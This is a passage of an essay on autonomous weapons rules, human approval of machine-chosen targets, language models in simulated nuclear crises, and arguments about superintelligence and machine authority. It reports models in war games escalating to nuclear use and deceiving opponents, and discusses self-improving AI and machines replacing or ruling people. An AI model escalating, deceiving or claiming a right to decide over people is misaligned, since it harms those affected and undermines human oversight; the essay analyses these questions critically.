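If the classifier were wrong only once in 1,000 times about each group, about 9% of the people it flagged would be civilians. If half the people in the area were fighters, as they might be near a front line, only 1% of the people the original classifier flagged would be civilians. So a commander can't judge from accuracy alone whether a weapon is safe to use. He also needs to know how common fighters are where he is sending it, and in a town he may have only a rough idea.

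### How the rules require judgement

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, allows autonomous weapons but requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define "appropriate". The Congressional Research Service, which advises US lawmakers, explains that the phrase requires broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but not manual control of it. On this reading, the commander who sent a weapon after the lorry could have exercised all the necessary judgement before launch.

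The directive also requires developers to test weapons under realistic conditions and to make the controls understandable to trained operators. A weapon should complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or request further instructions. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development begins and again before the armed forces use them, although the deputy secretary of defence can waive these reviews if there is an urgent military need. Some systems that protect ships and bases from incoming missiles are exempt if a person supervises them.

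International talks on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) have taken place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols already cover mines and blinding lasers. From 2024 to 2026, a group of governmental experts drafted elements of a possible agreement, with each of the treaty's 128 parties holding a veto. The group adopted its text on 4 September 2026. Its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, summarised the text the following week, according to a transcript in the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. The text describes which weapons count as LAWS, affirms that the existing laws of war apply to them, and requires control and human judgement to ensure that their use complies with the law. It also covers ways to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life and who is responsible for its use.

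The definition depends on what a system can do. In a UN transcript from the day of adoption, in den Bosch explained that the group had considered but not adopted proposals to define these weapons by purpose or primary function. A state therefore can't escape the definition by saying it designed a weapon for something else. He also explained that personnel might choose a specific group of targets themselves, such as a particular enemy formation, but that a weapon still counts as autonomous if they give it only a category, such as tanks, and it determines which ones to attack.

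States disagree about what the words "control and human judgement" commit them to. Türkiye put on record that the words create no legal standard beyond existing law and don't require constant direct control. The United States praised the paragraphs on human judgement as a critical advance. Panama regretted that the report lacked elements Panama considered critical, including practical guidance on applying human judgement and control. All the states could probably accept the phrase partly because it leaves so much undefined.

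The group also dropped some stricter language. An earlier draft, the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), would have told states not to manufacture, acquire or transfer weapons they couldn't use lawfully. In the UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript from the last week of talks, in den Bosch explained that he had removed this paragraph because some delegations wouldn't accept "shall", which sounded to them like a treaty, and he feared that "should" would weaken duties states already had.

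The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants rules that depend less on what each army considers appropriate. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) supports using the draft elements as the basis for a treaty but proposes two additions. The first would ban autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons wouldn't create a significant risk of violations against wounded or surrendering soldiers as well as civilians. It also worries that police forces or criminals would acquire them.

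The second addition would limit autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. An autonomous weapon could not attack the lorry outside the bakery, which is a military target only because of how fighters are using it. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying passengers. In terms of the illustration above, almost every warship is military, so the weapon would have few civilian objects to flag by mistake. Both additions would make the machine's classifications easier and the commander's evaluation go out of date less often.

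### The Review Conference of November 2026

The parties to the convention met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 to decide what to do with the experts' text. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three campaign organisations had called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, proposed starting negotiations on a binding agreement, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026).

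Russia and the United States opposed binding rules. At the preparatory meeting in September, Russia said that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that states should decide for themselves how to exercise human control. The United States asked for a mandate of several years so that experts could work out how existing law applies. APR's *Killer robots* reports that at the conference, Russia delayed the start by objecting to the agenda, and the United States proposed five years of discussion about optional guidelines.

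The delegates reached a compromise early on 21 November. Some had objected to the word "negotiate", so the parties agreed to "develop" an instrument instead, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The expert group will continue working in 2027 and 2028. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the group can make recommendations on the instrument's legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol.

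The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement, though the UN secretary-general had wanted states to conclude a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The ICRC said the parties had missed an opportunity. Both descriptions are fair, because the parties now have a text they all accepted and a deadline for recommending its legal form, but they haven't promised to be bound by anything new.

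The outcome is a poor guide to how many governments want a treaty, because the convention works by consensus. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had backed a resolution calling for negotiations. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, counted more than 95 countries that supported a treaty during the conference, according to Anews. The coalition has suggested moving negotiations to the General Assembly, where no single country has a veto. A treaty negotiated there could set a standard, but it wouldn't bind states that didn't join, which might include those with the most advanced weapons.

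### Would better technology settle the matter?

In 2018, the United States argued in a paper submitted to the Geneva experts that autonomy could reduce civilian harm. For example, the paper said, munitions could disable themselves if they missed their targets, computers could help commanders notice civilians and predict the effects of a blast, and automated aiming could make strikes more accurate. It added that robots could reduce the need for soldiers to fire immediately in self-defence. Russia similarly told the preparatory meeting in September 2026 that autonomous weapons could significantly reduce harm.

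These benefits are plausible, but most of them come from better classification and prediction. An army could get them by using a computer to find the civilians near the bakery while leaving the decision to attack to a person. Like an autonomous weapon, a remotely controlled drone has no life to protect. The stronger military reasons for removing the person are speed and the enemy's ability to jam radio links, neither of which is humanitarian. Still, if an autonomous weapon did kill fewer civilians than the alternatives in the same conditions, that would be a serious argument for using it.

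One ICRC objection wouldn't depend on the results of such a comparison. Its legal adviser Georgia Hinds told NPR that algorithms making life-and-death decisions raise a fundamental ethical concern, which is "not something that you can fix with better technology". Her objection is close to the Pope's argument but quite different from the reasons in the ICRC's working paper, since a machine that reliably recognised surrender would reduce at least one of the risks described there.

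Hinds's objection is also hard to reconcile with the ICRC's willingness to allow autonomous attacks on tanks and warships, which have people inside. If an algorithm must never decide who lives and dies, a warship's crew seems to deserve the same protection as a soldier on foot. The ICRC could reply that a weapon aimed at a ship doesn't select people as targets. That difference is real, but it may matter little to the crew. The risk of mistakes explains the distinction between soldiers and warships better than the ethical principle does.

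In early 2026, a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon was partly about the same question. The Pentagon wanted permission to use Anthropic's Claude models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that such weapons might eventually prove critical to national defence, but that current AI systems were not reliable enough to power them. Better technology could therefore remove his stated objection, but not Hinds's.

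The Pentagon replied that it did not want to use AI for either purpose, but that a supplier shouldn't decide which lawful uses to allow. It declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. In March, a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the designation. American law has no specific ban on autonomous weapons, and Directive 3000.09 permits them after review, so "all lawful purposes" would have covered many of the uses that Anthropic wanted to exclude.

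### Whether approving a target is exercising judgement

Many proposals would let a machine suggest targets as long as a person approves each one. This approval protects people only if the person evaluates each suggestion rather than simply accepting it.

Automation bias makes human judgement harder to exercise. In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment in which students monitored gauges in a simulated cockpit. The gauges were always accurate, and some students also had a computer that was usually right. When the computer failed to point out an event, the students using it noticed the event 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the computer gave wrong advice that the gauges contradicted, the students followed the advice about 65% of the time.

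Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested automation bias in a military setting with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft and could change their answers after seeing a suggestion from an AI system or a human analyst. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most. A short training course might therefore make operators' decisions worse if it gave them confidence in the system without teaching them when it fails. However, the participants were members of the public rather than soldiers, and no lives depended on their answers.

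Soldiers have made similar errors with real weapons. On 23 March 2003, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. The computer had classified the plane as a missile heading towards the battery. The British inquiry found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. It also concluded that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the plane as its flight path changed. Less than two weeks later, another Patriot battery shot down an American navy jet and killed its pilot.

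The crew of the USS Vincennes made roughly the opposite mistake, because their computer was right about the airliner and they were wrong. They were fighting Iranian gunboats at the time and had only a few minutes to identify the plane. The display gave the plane's altitude but didn't directly show whether it was climbing or descending, so they had to compare successive readings under pressure. If operators trusted computers less, they might prevent another Tornado but not another Vincennes. They need to know when a particular computer is likely to be wrong, and to have enough time to check.

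The most serious allegations about this kind of approval concern Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024, the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published an investigation of a system called Lavender, based on interviews with six intelligence officers. According to the officers, Lavender marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war, and a sample check had found it wrong about 10% of the time. They said the army permitted strikes that would kill 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly checking that the person was a man, and had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

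The Israeli army denied this, saying that it doesn't use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one, and that Lavender is only a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It added that its analysts must examine each target independently to verify that an attack would be lawful. The officers were anonymous and outsiders haven't been able to inspect the system, so it is hard to establish how it worked. But the two accounts don't conflict on every point, since an army can require independent examinations that its officers don't carry out.

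If the officers' account is accurate, their approval involved very little judgement. Checking that a target is a man is an easy classification task, and it can't show whether he is a civilian. Someone else had already made the proportionality decision by setting a general limit on civilian deaths, so the officer who approved an attack didn't have to consider whether killing that militant was worth the lives of his neighbours.

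The illustration with 10,000 people shows how much a real check could achieve. Suppose an analyst uses separate evidence to review the 198 people the classifier flagged, and correctly identifies 90% of the fighters and 90% of the civilians. She would approve about 89 fighters and 10 civilians, so the civilian share of the targets would fall from a half to about a tenth. If she approved everyone, it would stay at a half. Her review would improve the result only if her mistakes were largely independent of the machine's. If she used the same phone records that misled the classifier, they would often mislead her too.

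Someone who approves a machine's target is exercising judgement if she has evidence of her own, enough time to use it, and a realistic chance of refusing without being punished for the delay. She also has to consider whether the attack is proportionate, not only whether the machine has identified the right person. How often operators reject targets would be useful evidence of whether they are exercising judgement. If they hardly ever do, either the machine is very accurate or the operators aren't really checking its targets.

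### Language models in simulated crises

A leader who asks a language model for advice during a crisis faces a similar problem, because it may be hard to tell whether the advice is good before acting on it. Researchers have studied how models might behave by having them play the leaders of countries in conflict.

In an early study, published in 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five language models each run simulations with eight fictional countries. All five tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The worst was a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to be helpful and safe. The same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with 214 national-security experts in an imaginary crisis between the United States and China. The models and experts often made similar choices, but the models could be more aggressive. When the models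 simulated discussions between advisers, the advisers disagreed much less than real experts do.

Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested newer models in a study published in February 2026. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games as the leaders of rival nuclear powers. On each turn, they could choose actions ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the games. No model gave in, even when losing badly, though models sometimes reduced the level of violence. They also tried to deceive each other and reasoned about what their opponents believed.

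The models could therefore reason about strategy in sophisticated ways, but this didn't make them cautious. This fits the distinction between reasoning well about means and having good ends. If a model treats the crisis as a contest to win, a nuclear strike may be just another move, whereas most human leaders since 1945 have considered it close to unthinkable.

There are good reasons not to read the 95% figure as a forecast. No real cities were at stake, and the models may have identified the scenario as a game. Games like this one usually begin with a serious confrontation, which makes escalation more likely than in ordinary diplomacy. Payne also had no human players to compare with the models, and people sometimes use nuclear weapons in war games too. Since models' choices can change greatly with the role a prompt assigns, telling them to protect their populations at all costs might have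 produced different results.

The effect of deadlines is more informative because it comes from comparing the same model with and without them. In games without a time limit, GPT-5.2 was usually restrained, and it lost. In games with a known final turn, it was much more aggressive and won most of the time. Someone who tested it only without deadlines would have concluded that it was a cautious adviser, but real crises often have deadlines.

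## Whether machines could surpass human reason

The models that played nuclear powers in Payne's games could plan and deceive, but nobody claimed they were better strategists than the best people. Whether machines could reason better than people depends partly on what "better" means.

### Faster, more numerous or smarter

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes three forms that superintelligence could take. A speed superintelligence could do whatever a human mind can do, but much faster. At 10,000 times the speed of a brain, it could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence would be a large number of minds that together far outperformed any group of people, even if none of them was brilliant. A quality superintelligence would be at least as fast as a person but vastly smarter, much as people are smarter than other animals.

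Each form would help with different tasks. Suppose a company wants a new malaria drug. A thousand systems working at once could examine a thousand times as many molecules as one could. A single faster system would do better at a long calculation in which every step depends on the one before. Neither would shorten a trial that has to follow patients for two years. And if everyone had misunderstood how the parasite works, the company might need a system with better ideas.

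Language models can already write a page in seconds, and their developers can run thousands of copies at once. Most of the disagreement is therefore about the quality of machines' reasoning, and about whether machines could improve themselves until they far exceeded us.

### The argument for an intelligence explosion

In 1951, Turing predicted that once machines could think, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", as Muehlhauser (2012) records in *AI Risk & Opportunity*. The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, later explained how this might happen. In a paper written in 1965, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), he imagined a machine that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than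 people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make. (He added a condition that people often leave out, which is that the machine must be docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.)

"Unquestionably" is too strong. Even if each machine could design a better one, the improvements might keep getting smaller.

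In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) set out the argument more carefully. He used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
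4. Therefore, there will be AI++ before too long.

He used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. He added "absent defeaters" to every line. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision to stop the research.

Chalmers gives two main reasons to accept the first premise. First, the brain seems to be a machine, in the sense that its parts follow physical laws, so people should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce what it does. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it faster. He measures intelligence entirely by behaviour here, which lets him set aside Searle's question of whether the machine would understand anything.

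The second premise depends on whether people create the first AI by a method they can keep improving to produce smarter systems, which Chalmers calls an extendible method. Parents already create human-level intelligence by having children, but they can't repeatedly improve the method to get cleverer children. Copying a brain might not be extendible either, since a more accurate copy wouldn't be smarter. But if developers created AI by training a program, they could probably improve the program or train it for longer.

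The third premise is Good's argument. It relies on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation of machines is 10% more intelligent than the last, the 49th will be more than 100 times as intelligent as the original. But if the gains start at 10% and halve with each generation, intelligence never rises more than about 21% above where it began.

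Chalmers regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind, but he thinks the most likely obstacle overall is that people or machines won't want to continue. So we can't use the argument to predict what will happen if governments or companies decide to stop.

### Gödel's theorem

Some philosophers reject the first premise because they think people can see mathematical truths that no machine could prove. Their argument is about formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules precise enough for a computer to check every proof. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. In 1931, Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic cannot prove some true statement of arithmetic.

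He did this by constructing a statement, G, that in effect means "this system contains no proof of G". If the system contained a proof of G, it would also contain a proof that G has a proof, which contradicts G. A consistent system therefore contains no proof of G. Since this is what G states, G is true.

In 1961, the philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that this shows minds are not machines. Whatever a machine can prove corresponds to some formal system, he reasoned, and a mathematician can see that the system's G is true even though the machine can't prove it. The physicist Roger Penrose defended a similar argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994).

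The difficulty is in how the mathematician knows that G is true. She has to reason as follows:

1. If the system is consistent, then G is true.
2. The system is consistent.
3. Therefore, G is true.

The machine can prove the first step too, but not the second, because Gödel also showed that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. The mathematician may have good reasons to think that a simple system is consistent. But to show that she isn't a machine, she would have to know that a system capturing everything she could ever prove was consistent. Hilary Putnam made this objection in 1960, before Lucas's paper appeared. Even great mathematicians can be wrong about the consistency of their own work. Gottlob Frege spent years on a system meant to provide a foundation for arithmetic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to tell him that it contained a contradiction.

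Lucas replied that people's contradictions are slips, which they correct when they notice them, whereas an inconsistent formal system proves every statement, including that 1 equals 2. But engineers could build a machine that withdrew a claim when it found a contradiction. Penrose relied on what mathematicians can establish in principle, after correcting their mistakes. Mathematicians would still need to know that their methods of correcting mistakes were sound.

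The philosopher C. H. Whiteley answered Lucas with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". Everyone except Lucas can consistently assert it, but this doesn't make them cleverer than Lucas.

Even if Lucas were right, he would have shown only that each machine misses some truths that a person could see. The machine could still be better at physics, law and nearly all of mathematics. Chalmers adds that Penrose thought the brain relied on quantum processes that no ordinary computer could reproduce. Those processes would still be physical, so engineers might be able to build a machine that used them.

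### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch accepts that machines could think as we do but denies that any higher kind of thinking exists. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people are universal explainers, who can in principle understand anything that can be understood. He compares people to computers, since an old laptop can run any program that a supercomputer can, given enough time and memory. A machine could therefore think faster or remember more than we do, but people could make up the difference with computers of their own.

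If Deutsch is right, Bostrom's third form of superintelligence doesn't exist, at least not as something permanently beyond us. But speed would still matter, since the laptop might take a century to produce tomorrow's weather forecast. If a person needed 500 years to understand what a machine worked out in a day, being able to understand it in principle would be little comfort.

Deutsch's claim that a single mind can understand any explanation may be true, but nobody has proved it. Turing proved only that a single machine can carry out any computation, and a person could carry out a program without understanding it, like the man in the Chinese room.

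### Whether intelligence has a single scale

A calculator is better than anyone at arithmetic but can't plan a holiday, so it is hard to say whether it is more or less intelligent than a toddler. If intelligence is a collection of different abilities, "more intelligent than any human" may not mean anything definite. After hearing Chalmers present his argument, the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci made a related complaint, published by IEET, that Chalmers wouldn't define AI, AI+ or AI++. Chalmers's published paper does define them, but only by assuming that people, mice and machines can all be ranked on one scale.

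Chalmers offers a version of the argument that doesn't need the scale. It requires an ability that can be used to improve itself, such as programming, because better programmers may be able to write even better programmers. It also requires that improving this ability improves others, such as solving scientific problems. He admits that some abilities might not improve with it, so a machine could become a thousand times better at programming while hardly becoming wiser.

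This reply makes the conclusion more modest, because there could be an explosion in some abilities and not in others. But people don't need a single scale to recognise that a machine has surpassed them. If a system did better than the best person at nearly every intellectual task, it would rank above people under almost any reasonable weighting of the tasks.

### Diminishing returns

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, is willing to assume that machines may reach something like human intelligence, but he doubts that their intelligence would then grow as fast and for as long as the singularity hypothesis requires. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in seven and a half months, grows a thousandfold within 18 months, and then becomes infinite. Thorstad thinks such a claim needs extraordinary evidence, because growth often looks explosive and then levels off.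 In 1960, researchers calculated that the world's population would become infinite in 2026 if it kept following its past trend.

His other reasons are about what slows research down:

- Good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it led to less than one.
- One slow step can hold up everything else. If a job takes ten hours and a machine does nine of them instantly, the job still takes an hour.
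- Matter and energy set limits. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom.
- Large increases in computing power tend to bring modest increases in performance. Computers have used exponentially more power to play chess and predict the weather, but their results have improved only in a roughly straight line.

Thorstad illustrates the last point with computer chips. The best chips of 2022 had about 33 million times as many transistors as those of 1972, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent.

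Thorstad also thinks Chalmers has too little evidence for the proportionality thesis. Chalmers observes that Turing wasn't enormously more capable than an average person, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is a single example from the beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available.

But diminishing returns don't have to stop progress. Between 1971 and 2014, research on chips became about 18 times less productive, but chips kept improving at the same rate because companies spent far more on it. Bostrom expresses the speed of progress as design effort divided by the difficulty of the next improvement. If machines can do research, design effort could grow very quickly too. Thorstad replies that Bostrom's examples show how progress might be fast at first, but not how it could stay fast.

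In *Rebooting the singularity*, Tom Davidson and a co-author defend the idea of an intelligence explosion. They consider a weaker version of the idea much easier to support than the strong one, and nearly as worrying for safety. Machines that became much more capable in a few years could cause serious problems even if progress then levelled off.

An online discussion of their paper shows why the effect of adding machine researchers is hard to predict. One of its authors asked readers to imagine copying a talented researcher called Ava. A company that kept hiring would eventually run out of good people, but every copy would be as good as Ava. A reader objected that all the copies would share her blind spots, and that science needs people who disagree. Both could be right about different work, since the copies might be excellent at running planned experiments but poor at noticing that the plan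 was wrong.

### Whether AI progress is feeding itself

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to measure whether AI is already improving itself fast enough to keep accelerating. They consider a loop in which better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps researchers find better algorithms. Progress would accelerate by itself, without more researchers or computers, if the product of three numbers were greater than 1:

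(return to research) × (effect of AI's capability on research) × (effect of better algorithms on capability) > 1

The second number is the percentage by which research effort rises when AI's capability rises by 1%, and the third is the percentage by which capability rises when algorithms become 1% more efficient. The first compares the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency with the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that both have roughly tripled each year, so the return to research is about 1. They put the third number at about 6.5. The condition is then

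1 × *e* × 6.5 > 1

so *e*, the effect of capability on research, must be greater than about 0.15. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. On this scale, each extra point would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the actual figure has been around 9% since companies began using AI agents to write code. The product is therefore about 0.6, and progress would gradually slow if companies stopped adding researchers and computers.

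Cunningham and colleagues call this a rough calculation, and the 9% is its weakest part because it relies on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, which vary a lot. Technical workers in one survey thought AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while the reported figure at Anthropic was about 4 times. The effect also seems to be growing, so the product could soon exceed 1.

Even fully automating AI research wouldn't guarantee an intelligence explosion, contrary to what Good thought. If each discovery made the next much harder, progress could still slow down. Progress could also accelerate in a narrow set of skills, such as making training more efficient, without accelerating similarly in everything else people use reason for.

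Other researchers disagree about how close self-sustaining progress is. According to Exame, more than 20 researchers suggested in a September 2026 paper that AI might be able to carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028, although they called the extrapolations tentative. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern machine learning, told Alliancy the same month that large language models are not a viable path to human-level intelligence. If he is right, a loop that only produces better language models could accelerate without leading to what Good described.

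### Where systems stood in late 2026

Whether LeCun is right depends partly on how well current systems handle problems unlike those they trained on. The benchmark ARC-AGI-3 tests this with simple games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan how to win. People with no previous experience have solved every game.

ARC-AGI-3 scores a system on how many actions it takes compared with the second-best of ten people who were new to the game, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. If that person needs 10 actions and the system needs 20, the system scores (10/20)², or 25%, for that level. A system scores 100% if it does at least as well as this person on every level. Because the second-best of ten is a rather good player, many ordinary people would score less.

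When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, no leading model reached 1%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July. In September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard set-up and 99.9% on another. It needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

The two set-ups differ in what the model can remember. In the standard one, it keeps only the notes it chooses to write. In the other, it also keeps its earlier reasoning, and software compresses the history when it gets too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that similar settings had greatly improved the scores of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepts such settings if they are available to everyone and weren't designed for the test, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI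 claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. The standard set-up is better for comparing models, but the other may be fairer for comparing models with people, because people remember what they were planning a moment ago.

High scores could also reflect practice. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of the games became public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games, Opus 5's gain over its predecessor was much smaller, and it did worse than its predecessor on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. This evidence covers one model on one private test, but it is a reason to wait for Astra's results on games its developers couldn't have anticipated.

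FrontierMath Tier 4 tests a different ability, solving problems that challenge professional mathematicians but have definite answers a computer can check. The best score was about 5% when Epoch AI launched the benchmark in July 2025. By September 2026, Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems, according to QbitAI, though a mathematician still had to choose the problems and know the answers.

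An open problem is a better test of whether a system can go beyond what people know. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, which concerns networks that stay in one piece if any single link is removed. It states that every such network has a collection of loops that together use each link exactly twice. If the proof is correct, a machine has found a proof that mathematicians had sought for decades, though people had recognised that the question was worth asking.

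Research also requires deciding which questions and results matter. Kirgis and colleagues tested this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026) by giving agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two papers are too few to establish a general limit, and the agents didn't use the strongest model now available. But the study suggests that a system can have the technical skill to do research before it can reliably produce work that experts accept.

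### When experts expect it

Past forecasts of superhuman machines are a good reason for caution. Chalmers lists several. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000. In 1993, the novelist Vernor Vinge predicted greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030. In 1996, Eliezer Yudkowsky predicted a singularity by 2021, an estimate he later abandoned. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

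Experts still disagree by decades about when AI might surpass human abilities. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026 about artificial general intelligence, which it defined as AI that outperforms the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree that it existed before 2100. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050. In July, the median Metaculus forecast for a general AI system, which was defined differently, was 2032. In May, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a roughly 60% chance that an AI system would build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028.

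Clark knows a lot about the most advanced systems, but he also works for a company that sells them. The experts may be too cautious, since the institute itself found that they seemed to substantially underestimate recent progress on benchmarks. Some of the disagreement is also about definitions, since a system could design its own successor long before it was better at law than most lawyers.

### Whether greater intelligence brings better ends

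If a machine did surpass us, much would depend on its goals. Hume and Kant disagreed about whether reason can choose ends, and Bostrom's answer is closer to Hume's. His 2012 paper *The Superintelligent Will* proposed the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any ultimate goal. For example, a superintelligent machine's only goal might be to make as many paperclips as possible.

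Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. The thesis is hard to deny on this definition. If an engineer reversed the scoring in a chess program, the program would use the same skill to try to lose.

Moral realists, who think some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes, can object that this definition leaves out part of reason. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about pain on every day except future Tuesdays, and would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache next Wednesday. The man may plan perfectly, but Parfit thought his preference was irrational. If Parfit was right, a machine better than us at recognising reasons of every kind should recognise that some goals are not worth having.

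For this to make a superintelligent machine good, there have to be moral truths, the machine has to discover them, and its discoveries have to change what it does. The last seems the least certain. A man on a crowded bus may know he should give up his seat and stay in it anyway. A Kantian would reply that he isn't fully rational, but Bostrom can answer that a machine could also fall short of full rationality in this sense and still plan far better than we do.

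Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object on different grounds, arguing that people who worry about superintelligence use "intelligence" in two senses. When these people claim that machines will surpass us, they mean general intelligence, which would include the ability to think about one's goals, but when they claim that the machines could have any goal, they mean only skill at finding means. A machine that could think about anything people can think about could surely ask whether a goal such as making paperclips was worth pursuing.

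A machine built to maximize paperclips could ask whether to change its goal, but it would need some standard to answer by. If it judged a new goal by how many paperclips would result, it would keep the old one. People who reconsider a goal usually care about other things too, such as a friend whom their ambition has hurt. A machine with many values might therefore improve its goals by thinking about them, while a machine with only one might not.

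The orthogonality thesis also concerns only what is possible. Developers train language models on human writing and then reward them for behaving well, so those models might usually have fairly human goals. Whether they did would depend on how well the training worked, not on how intelligent the models were.

Chalmers suggests that if Kant was right that greater rationality brings greater morality, an intelligence explosion would bring a "morality explosion" with it. He leans towards Hume's view that reason doesn't determine values, but isn't certain. Even a morally superior machine might not do what we want. Chalmers notes that if the value of a life depends on its intelligence and complexity, one could argue that it would be good for machines to replace us.

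### Whether better reasoning gives a right to decide

If a machine reasoned better than anyone and also had good goals, one could argue that it should rule. Plato concluded in the *Republic* that those who know best should rule, comparing a city to a ship whose sailors quarrel over who should steer while ignoring the one person who understands navigation.

The philosopher David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the inference that someone who knows better therefore has the right to give orders. A paediatrician who lives next door may know better than a child's parents when the child should go to bed, but she has no right to walk in and turn off the light.

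Joseph Raz gives expertise more weight. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he argues that an authority is normally legitimate if people will comply better with the reasons they already have by following its directives than by relying on their own judgement. A diabetic who wants to stay healthy could then have good reason to let a machine set her insulin dose, even when the dose seems wrong to her. But Raz makes an exception for matters in which it is more important to decide for oneself than to decide well, so even a machine that was excellent at predicting happy marriages would have no right to arrange one.

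People would also need good evidence that the machine was better. Forecasting tournaments can provide this for predictions, but no similar test can show whether a city should have spent its money on a hospital or a school. If a quality superintelligence judged such questions by insight that people couldn't follow, people would have to trust it without knowing whether they should. If Deutsch is right, they could at least ask it to explain, and it might be worth spending a year to understand the explanation before making a decision whose effects would last for generations.

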